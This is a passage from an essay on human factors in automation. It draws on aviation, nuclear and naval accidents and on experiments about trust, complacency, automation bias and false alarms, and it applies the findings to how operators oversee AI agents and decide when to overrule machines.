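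Norman imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The captain would still not have been flying, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction. Norman concludes that automation is most troublesome when it is capable enough to take over a task but not to keep people informed about it, and he suggests making it either less capable or more capable.

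Norman's own evidence complicates his argument. The crew of the 747 and another crew whose aircraft was leaking fuel both had a clue, because the autopilot had turned the pilots' control wheel as it compensated. Norman later took part in an informal simulation of the fuel leak, and the flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. Feedback therefore has to be noticeable as well as present. But this makes Norman's claim harder to refute, since anyone can call a display inadequate after a crew has missed it.

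People are not always good at keeping each other informed either. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman rightly uses such cases to argue that silence is dangerous even without automation, but they also make his talkative first officer look a little idealised.

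Being passive can also do harm by itself, as Endsley and Kiris found with full automation. Better displays might not have replaced the thinking that the automation did for their participants. Norman later put more weight on this side of the problem. In an essay on self-driving cars, he recalled the paper as a warning that people become complacent when automation does nearly everything.

Feedback is still the easiest part of the problem for a designer to change. In the three accidents below, operators had some feedback, but it did not give them the information they needed most.

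### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was new to the 777, and the pilot monitoring him was making his first flight as an instructor. The table follows the sequence of events in the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

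| Moment | State of the machine | What the crew could see | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is too high, and the flying pilot selects "flight level change" | It starts to climb, because the selected altitude is above it | The mode's label, and the climb | The flying pilot had expected a faster descent. The instructor, probably busy with the flaps, did not notice the mode |
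| The flying pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle goes into HOLD and stops controlling speed | The label HOLD, which nobody noticed | The autothrottle would maintain the approach speed |
| 500 feet above the airport | The engines are idling and the speed is falling | The correct speed of 137 knots, but a descent of 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700 | Apparently, that they could continue the approach |
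| About 200 feet | Still idling | Low speed, and lights by the runway showing that the aircraft is too low | They knew they were low and slow, but did not yet abandon the landing |
| Below 100 feet | The instructor adds power, too late | About 110 knots | They had to climb away |

All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged and maintained the speed, according to Roger Cox, who examined the crew's operations for the NTSB. It would have done so if both flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, but this crew never had both switches off at once.

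Boeing said the system had worked properly and blamed only the pilots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed but also blamed the design. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB named the crew's handling and monitoring as the probable cause. It added that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had inadequately described a complex system, which made a mode error more likely.

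The mistaken belief does not excuse the crew, because the airspeed was displayed throughout. NTSB investigators attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. But a pilot who thinks a machine is controlling the speed has less reason to check it, so a misunderstanding about a mode can cause what later looks like inattention. The label HOLD accurately described the levers, but a pilot who noticed it could easily have taken it to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. A warning that nothing was controlling the speed would have been much harder to misread.

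### Three Mile Island

Operators can misjudge the state of a system without confusing its modes, as they did in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The operators believed the valve had closed, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent.

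As more coolant escaped, the coolant pressure was falling, the pipe leading from the valve was hotter than normal, and radiation in the containment building was rising. But the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, read high, so the operators wrongly concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. According to BTW Media, it took them about two hours and 22 minutes to close a second valve and stop the leak.

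The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the company had responded by installing the light, but the light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. With a sensor on the valve itself, the operators might have stopped the leak within minutes. The President's Commission also found that they had received no specific training in the dangers of coolant reaching boiling point in the core. They could have found the leak from the other instruments, but only if they had known how to interpret the readings together.

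### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) describes how the destroyer turned into the tanker's path after its crew thought they had lost steering. The sequence was:

1. The captain decided to move control of the engines from the helm to a second station, the lee helm. In making the change on touch screens, the crew also moved the steering without meaning to. The rudder still worked, but only the lee helm could now command it. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and believed that the steering had failed.
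2. The crew tried to slow down. The controls for the port and starboard propellers were no longer linked, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port side, apparently believing that both would respond. The uneven thrust helped to turn the ship to port, which would have looked like more evidence of a steering failure.
3. Sailors in a compartment at the stern took over the steering and briefly turned the rudder further to port. The ships collided at 5:24 in the morning, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died.

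Steering was available throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. The crew had been using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental steering transfers. PassageMaker reproduced NTSB findings that the touch-screen design made such errors more likely and that the ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

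The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight, which left the crew badly trained, as the probable cause. It also listed the bridge team's "loss of situation awareness", but the accidental transfer explains more than that phrase does. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, Professional Mariner reported. A sailor can see and feel whether two levers are moving together, but the crew would still need a clear display of which station has control.

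### How experiments simulate failure

Nothing was broken in the 777's autothrottle or the destroyer's steering. Many experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, use a much simpler event, in which the automation works for a while and then stops. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson criticise this approach, using three aviation events to argue that researchers often define failure too narrowly. Real failures can involve degraded sensors (Air France 447), logic that the crew cannot see (Asiana 214), or several interacting systems (the destroyer).

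An operator whose automation has plainly stopped knows to take over, but the Asiana crew first had to discover that they needed to. Response times measured after an obvious failure therefore probably underestimate how long operators would take to respond to a hidden one.

This criticism also bears on the dispute about the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues dismissed the 2019 nuclear study partly because a valve had failed, not the automation. A broader definition of automation failure would weaken that objection. But Skraaning and Jamieson accept that a definition can also be too broad. If researchers could choose whether to count any mishap in an automated plant as an automation failure, they could protect almost any prediction from a bad result.

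Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) replied with *Framing Automation and Human Error*, which proposes a complementary way to classify these events, based on how people and automation interact. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke proposes studying how a whole group of people and machines responds. This approach suits the destroyer case, where sailors at three stations affected the ship's course. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) is closer to Norman's view, arguing that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is performing as designed.

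Tests of a new tool should include both obvious and hidden failures. Sarter and Woods did some of this when they cut off the landing beam without telling the pilots.

### Systems without a list of modes

A flight management system has a finite list of modes, so a pilot could in principle learn them all, and a display can show which one is active. An AI-based system may have no such list. A language model's answer to the same request can depend on what the user typed earlier, and a learned control agent may change its behaviour gradually as traffic or weather changes. Designers can't label every condition that affects the output.

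Operators cannot misidentify the mode of an AI-based system that has no modes, but understanding what the system is doing and predicting what it will do next are still difficult, and probably harder than in a system with modes. Updates could add to the difficulty. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots submitted 54 reports of rejected entries, often because the required format differed between versions, and some of the resulting delays contributed to altitude violations. Retraining an AI-based system could change much more than the format of an entry.

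These findings come from accidents and experiments involving conventional automation, so applying them to learned systems is still mostly inference. In a commentary, Cooke raises autonomy as a further complication but does not test how operators cope with it. In another commentary, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points to the limits of the concept of automation failure as the boundaries of a system expand. That problem is likely to grow when an AI agent works through several other tools.

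Some of the remedies don't depend on modes. A controller's display could show both whether the agent has told an aircraft to turn and whether the aircraft has started turning, a distinction the light at Three Mile Island didn't show. The display could also show who controls each aircraft and warn clearly if nobody does.

Norman wanted a machine that reports when it is working unusually hard, which is harder to build. He thought programmers could easily do this for a particular known problem but did not know how to do it in general. An AI agent could comment on a wider range of situations, but its comments might be wrong.

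Sarter and Woods's method would be a good way to test whether controllers can predict such an agent. At quiet moments in a simulation, researchers could ask controllers what the agent will do if an aircraft fails to respond or a storm closes its route, and then simulate that event. The scenarios should include situations the controllers did not meet in training, since they have no list of modes to learn. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after each update to the agent.

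## Trust, complacency and automation bias

Few operators understand an automatic system well enough to predict everything it will do, so they have to decide how far to depend on it. Human factors researchers use four terms for this that people often mix up. A controller with a conflict detection tool can illustrate all of them:

- **Trust** is an attitude toward the machine. The controller expects the tool to warn of any conflict in the sector.
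- **Reliance** is what the operator does with the machine's output. While the tool shows no conflicts, the controller stops comparing altitudes and plans a route around a storm.
- **Complacency** is checking an automatic system less often than its real failure rate warrants. The tool often misses conflicts between climbing aircraft, but the controller hardly looks at those either.
- **Automation bias** is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to report, in place of one's own search for evidence. The tool proposes a turn towards a third aircraft, and the controller issues it although that aircraft is plainly visible on the radar.

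Trust influences how much people rely on automation but doesn't fully determine it. A controller who distrusts a tool may still depend on it when traffic is too heavy to manage without it. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control.

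### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish three problems in how people use automation. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect or underuse it. Designers and managers abuse it when they automate a task without due regard for how this will affect the people who work with the system. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

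Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The misuse occurred in 1995, when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Uber's arrangement in Tempe would count as abuse, because it left one person to watch the road for a whole shift with no useful warning from the car.

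Attributing an accident to complacency or automation bias can mean blaming the operators too quickly. The Royal Majesty's satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal and was estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver showed this only in small letters on its own display, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimate. The crew had other ways to check their position and used them badly, but a designer could have made the loss of signal much harder to overlook.

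### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People base it on what the machine has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. A controller might trust a conflict tool because it has been right all month, because its calculations make sense, or because it was designed for that kind of airspace. Past performance is the easiest basis to acquire but the least useful in situations that are new to the tool.

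Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which sometimes calls for less trust. They use the term resolution for how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between good and bad performance. A tool might detect 99 per cent of conflicts between aircraft in level flight but only 80 per cent of those involving a climb or descent. If both kinds are equally common, a controller who expects it to catch about 90 per cent overall is right on average, but will waste time checking level traffic and miss conflicts that involve a climb or descent.

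To detect this problem, researchers need to know how operators' trust and checking vary between situations, and how well the tool performs in each. Asking operators to rate their trust in the tool from one to seven would not reveal the problem.

### Experiments on missed failures and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system detected either 87.5 or about 56 per cent of malfunctions, a rate that stayed constant for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

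After about 20 minutes of handling several tasks, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This suggests that the people with several tasks had shifted their attention to the manual ones. Varying the reliability of automation is not a practical way to keep operators alert, but the result helps explain why steady performance makes people check less.

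A group without automation is the best comparison for judging what an aid does to people. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and said that the gauges and map were always right. The averages per person were:

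| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instruction |
| All 100 | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

With the aid, each person gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid was worth having if all errors matter equally, but in a cockpit they don't, and an aid is most likely to fail in the unusual situations where a wrong response does the most harm.

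Excessive trust does not obviously explain these errors, because the students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Yet only one of them resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed every one. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They apparently relied on the aid because they thought the job was partly its responsibility, even if they doubted how well it would perform.

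Results for pilots matter more than results for students, who work for course credit and have little reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The automation sometimes made errors without reporting them, such as not loading a new altitude properly. Pilots missed about 55 per cent of these errors.

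The same pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, pilots said that such a message alone would not establish that there was a fire. Some remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

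The shutdowns have more charitable explanations. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who have not been following events closely may doubt themselves before they doubt the computer. Pilots may also have reasoned that an unnecessary shutdown is much less dangerous than an unattended fire. That could justify acting on weak evidence, but not skipping the other indicators, which take a few seconds to check. It also doesn't explain the false memories. These are a problem for investigators too, because a crew may sincerely report that they checked an instrument when they only saw what they expected to see.

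Air traffic controllers show a similar pattern. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts in simulated traffic. It improved their performance and reduced their workload while it worked. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the tool.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which had developed mostly separately. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator who isn't looking at the original data can't notice what an aid missed or what contradicts its advice. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as in the 1993 experiment. Both problems affect experts as well as novices.

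### What training and accountability change

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The claim about automation bias is strong, and whether it is true depends on what "prevent" means.

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group was also told about the two typical errors (missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong) and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

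Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for those told they must check and 3.8 for those told they could. Training helped, but students who knew what mistake to avoid still made it more than 40 per cent of the time. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person had any effect. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, a workload perhaps similar to a busy copilot's. None of these measures reduced the number of events people missed when the aid gave no alert.

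People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being warned that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with the help of an aid, and measured how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more than those who had not, but still not everything they needed to. This fits Bainbridge's advice to train operators on faults they have not met before.

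Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their study that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports the same relationship for students and for commercial pilots, apparently including Mosier's pilots. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so a company can't assume that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful.

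In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots probably feel accountable for their flying already, in which case such an instruction would add little.

Organisations also affect reliance in other ways. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita divide the causes of automation bias between users, technical design and organisations. They compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, whose crews worked under different expectations about how much to leave to the machine. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A crew member who is trained to accept the system's classifications and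 has seconds to decide has little opportunity to resist automation bias alone.

### When a check is worth making

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers had identified complacency, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove it. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out how often the operator should look, then show that the operator looks less often than that. Checking too often is also a mistake, since it takes time from other work.

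The simplest version of such a standard compares the cost of a check with the loss it might avoid. If p is the probability that the machine is wrong, L the loss if nobody catches the error, and C the cost of checking, a check pays when:

p × L > C

Suppose checking a proposed turn takes a controller one unit of effort, and accepting a wrong turn does harm equivalent to 1,000 units. Checking is then worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than once in 1,000 proposals. If it is wrong once in 200 near storms, the expected loss from not checking is 5 units, so the controller should check. If it is wrong once in 5,000 in clear weather, the expected loss is 0.2 units, and the controller can reasonably accept the turn unchecked. This controller will eventually accept a wrong turn in clear weather without having been complacent.

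The rule holds only if a check always finds the error. If it finds only a fraction d of errors, a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > C, so a superficial check may not be worth making even when the danger is serious. C also changes during a shift, because a ten-second delay matters much more when four pilots are waiting for instructions than on a quiet night.

When operators watch something continuously, they have to decide how often to look. Let a glance cost C, let faults occur at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and let each minute of an unnoticed fault cost K. Looking every T minutes costs C/T in glances. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval, which adds λKT/2. The sum is lowest when:

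T = √(2C / λK)

If a fault occurs once in 6,000 minutes and each minute it goes unnoticed is as bad as having to make 300 glances, the best interval between glances is √40 minutes, or about six. If the automation becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles. Operators are right to check reliable automation less often, but the frequency of their checks should fall proportionally less than the failure rate. The formula would need changing for a fault that is harmless for ten minutes and then disastrous.

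By this standard, the 1993 experiment doesn't establish complacency, because it measured how many malfunctions people detected, not how often they looked. Bahner's experiment comes closer, since it compared what people checked with what they needed to check. Skitka's students could see the correct information on the same screen, so checking took little effort. But a wrong button press had almost no consequences for them, and some may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Pilots in a simulator also know that ignoring a fire indicator won't hurt anyone.

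Moray and Inagaki's standard is hard to apply outside a laboratory. Nobody can learn from experience that a system fails once in a million uses, and a newly installed tool has no service record. People also value the losses differently, so an airline that wants quick departures may disagree with a captain who will be on the aircraft about how much checking is enough. After an accident, everyone will think the potential loss was large. Still, the standard is better than calling people complacent because they missed something, the kind of circular explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised as a folk model.

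### False alarms

Operators who ignore a warning have often learned that it is usually false, though they can look complacent. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation. They blame designers who set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is.

The arithmetic surprises most people. Take an alarm that detects 99 per cent of real events and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of periods without one. If one period in 1,000 contains a real event, then 100,000 periods contain 100 real events, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 1 per cent of the other 99,900 periods, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are true. In general, with an event rate b, a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F:

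share of alarms that are true = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

Designers can change the outcome by adjusting an alerting system's sensitivity or its threshold, which corresponds to a human observer's criterion. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on warnings of conflicts between aircraft, distinguishes the two. The next table compares changes to each, per 100,000 periods. The last row shows how the original detector would perform with a stricter threshold, as calculated from the signal detection model.

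| Alarm | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every event, same false alarm rate | 100 | 0 | 999 | 9% |
| Original detector, stricter threshold | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% |

Detecting every real event barely changes the share of alarms that are true, because nearly all alarms occur during the many periods when nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses five more real events. Designers worried about liability may prefer the looser threshold, because investigators will blame the equipment for a missed event but the operator for a slow response.

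Operators respond slowly to the first alarm because about ten in every 11 of its alerts are false. Under the checking rule, looking is still worthwhile if the event is serious, since 0.09 × L may be far more than C. But an operator halfway through something important has good reason to finish it first. Some people also leave alarms unanswered. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did this with the first alarm, choosing at random which alerts to answer, would respond to only about nine of the 99 real events it caught.

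Organisations also underuse alarms. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 people. Controllers had a system that could have warned them the aircraft was too low, but the FAA had deliberately restricted it because it produced so many nuisance alarms. The NTSB listed that decision as a contributing factor.

False alarms may also damage trust more than misses do. Operators can show trust in an alarm by responding when it sounds and by assuming that all is well when it doesn't. Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms affected both behaviors, while missed events seemed to affect only the second. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how the mix of errors affects operators, using an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions in a simulated drone task.

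With a likelihood alarm, designers don't have to choose a single threshold. The alarm shows how probable the event is, for instance with two colours or the words "possible" and "likely". If the alarm in the table used the stricter threshold for "likely" and the original one for "possible", operators would get 194 "likely" alarms, about half of them true, and 904 "possible" alarms, only five of them true. They could interrupt other work to respond to the "likely" alarms and check the "possible" ones when they had time.

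Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested likelihood alarms in 1988 with people who were also doing a tracking task. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention better without necessarily adding to their workload. The risk is that operators stop checking "possible" alarms altogether and miss the five real events. With a single strict threshold, they would miss those events anyway and have no signal to go back to.

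### How controllers learn what to trust

In most of these experiments, people used an unfamiliar aid for a few hours at most, whereas controllers use the same tools for years. Procter and Rouncefield studied how the British controllers decide what to trust. They took notes while observing the controllers, then interviewed them to check their own understanding of what they had seen, and sorted the transcripts by theme.

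Controllers recheck a tool where they know it is weak. They learn about these weaknesses partly from colleagues, so a controller who is surprised by a tool can warn everyone on the shift. They also draw on their understanding of how the tool works. For example, a controller who knows that conflict detection assumes pilots will follow their clearances has a reason to look again when a pilot is slow to start a turn. Comparing two tools' outputs helps only if the tools can fail independently, since tools that use the same faulty flight plan will give matching outputs.

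In Lee and See's terms, these controllers seem to have good resolution, because they vary their trust in a tool with the situation. But they are also trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. That training resembles the checking rule with a very large L, where a check is almost always worth making.

Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in a similar way, taking more shortcuts with those they know well. They regularly share shifts with the same group, called a watch, partly to learn each other's styles. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers also trust how the institution trains and qualifies its staff. That gives them a baseline for working with someone they hardly know.

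An AI agent would start with no reputation among the controllers on a watch. Certification could give it the same baseline trust as a newly qualified colleague, but controllers would still have to learn its weaknesses. Procter and Rouncefield argue that designers should build interfaces that help controllers adjust their trust in real time, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting. They also want training to cover an agent's methods, its limits and the criteria for judging its performance.

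Field studies of this kind are good at finding unwritten practices that a designer might accidentally destroy. For example, replacing two tools with one could unintentionally remove controllers' means of cross-checking. But observation does not establish how often controllers check, or whether they check in the right places. That would require comparing their checks with records of when the tools were wrong. Controllers may also be more careful when watched, and in interviews they may describe how the work should be done rather than how they do it. Procter and Rouncefield don't report how many hours they observed or how many people they interviewed, and they say that a full account is still in preparation.

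### Relying on AI

Recent experiments suggest that knowing about AI does not stop people from following its mistakes. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were sound for half the doctors, but for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Doctors with sound recommendations scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73 per cent for those with flawed ones.

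The gap combines the harm from errors with the lost benefit of good advice, because doctors in the comparison group had correct recommendations for every case. It therefore does not establish that bad advice is worse than none. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects, as Skitka's students without an aid did. Written cases leave out the patient, whose answers might have exposed a mistake. The experiment also put errors into half of the second group's cases, far more than a usable tool would make, and doctors who met a wrong answer once a month might well be less watchful.

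*Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes one way that a system's advice misleads people. They start from the recommendation and look for evidence about it instead of first forming their own view, so their check is no longer independent of the recommendation. A controller who has already read "turn left" looks for reasons why a left turn would or would not work, and may never consider leaving the aircraft on its current heading. An agency could have controllers commit to their own answer before they see the tool's, at least on a sample of cases, but this gives up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

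HFES also wants AI systems to show users how reliable they are in the current situation and their confidence in each recommendation. This could improve resolution as well as average trust, provided the stated confidence is accurate. A tool that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence would make calibration worse. Separate experiments have examined whether explanations help people calibrate their trust.

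The checking rule shows why language models are hard to supervise. A conventional conflict tool has a few known weak spots, so a controller can save effort by checking only those. If a language model's errors are scattered among answers that all look equally sound, the probability of error, p, is about the same for every answer, and the operator must check either all of them or none. Thoroughly checking a diagnosis or a clearance can also take nearly as long as working it out from scratch, in which case the advice saves very little time.

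The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends retraining operators each time the software changes. Controllers with an updated conflict detection tool would need to learn its new features and also its hit and false alarm rates for level, climbing and diverted traffic. Comparing these with the old version's rates would show them which checking habits to keep.

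## Authority between operator and machine

An operator who has learned when to distrust a tool still needs permission to overrule it and enough time to do so. Authority is the right to make decisions and to overrule those made by another person or a machine. Ability is the capacity to carry out the right decision in the time available. Responsibility is the obligation to answer for the result.

Automation can separate authority from the ability to use it and from responsibility for the outcome. Suppose a conflict-resolution tool will instruct an aircraft to turn unless the controller vetoes the instruction within five seconds. The controller has authority over the turn, but can't use it if they spend those five seconds talking to another pilot. If the turn causes a collision, investigators will still ask why the controller didn't veto it.

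### The argument for final human authority

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of proposed guidelines from NASA, made the best-known case that the operator must stay in command. Billings assumed that pilots would continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, and noted that US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority to match. Dekker (2014), in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings applying the same reasoning to controllers: "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority." The argument has three steps:

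1. The operator is responsible for the outcome.
2. People can be responsible only for what they control.
3. So the operator must be able to overrule the machine.

The first premise accurately describes the law for pilots. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told a 2026 conference that pilots can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (*Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Aerospace America, 2026). But laws can change, and some rules already move responsibility along with authority. When a pilot departs from a clearance to follow a collision avoidance system, international rules relieve the controller of responsibility for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre.

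Responsibility can also be shared. In its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024), the international air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA) rejects the distinction between human and technical failure because people build the technology as well as use it. It treats every failure as human and asks how to divide responsibility among the people involved. If designers share the responsibility, Billings's argument would give them some claim to authority too.

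The second premise is plausible, but permission to overrule automation isn't enough to give a pilot control. A pilot who doesn't know that a system exists can't meaningfully overrule it. Billings therefore added that, to be in command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, informed about it and able to monitor the automation, which means the automation must be predictable. The pilot must also know what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about what the pilot intends.

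The conclusion fails when nobody could act in time, because the right to overrule the machine then gives the operator no control. Billings accepted that some tasks are so time-critical that automation has to do them. Keeping the operator formally in charge of such a task satisfies the third step of the argument but violates the second.

Apart from responsibility, Billings argued for human authority because people can reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that designers didn't foresee. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with them as part of routine work. This ability is a good reason to let pilots overrule a machine in a situation it wasn't designed for, but a weaker one when the pilot has made a mistake or lost consciousness.

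### When there is too little time

Inagaki and Sheridan argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012) that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. People have limited capabilities, so a machine should sometimes be able to take authority from them automatically. The paper deals mainly with driving. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) points out that an assistance system's authority limits how much it can help drivers who have misread the situation.

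In earlier work, Inagaki used the example of an engine failing during take-off. Below a certain speed the crew can still stop on the runway, and above it they must continue. A crew with several seconds left before reaching that speed can judge whether the engine-failure warning is genuine, but with only a fraction of a second left they can't, and an automatic decision may be safer.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the machine is about to act, and q the probability that the person would avert a real danger unaided. Let r be the probability that the person stops a needless action in time. L is the loss if nobody averts a real danger, and F the loss if a needless action goes ahead. If the machine always averts a real danger, and the person never blocks a correct action or reacts to a false warning, the expected losses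 are:

leave it to the person: p(1 − q)L

let the machine act, subject to override: (1 − p)(1 − r)F

The table applies this to two made-up systems, one that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground and one that pushes an airliner's nose down to prevent a stall.

| System | p | q | r | L | F | Loss with person | Loss with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pull-up | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 760 | 0.05 |
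| Stall prevention, easy to override | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Stall prevention, harder to override | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |

The fighter system should act even if the pilot can never override it, because a needless pull-up does little harm. The airliner system can destroy the aircraft by acting wrongly, so its safety depends on how often pilots stop its wrong actions. If they stop 90 per cent instead of 99.9 per cent, the system goes from ten times better than leaving the job to the pilot to ten times worse.

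### Überlingen

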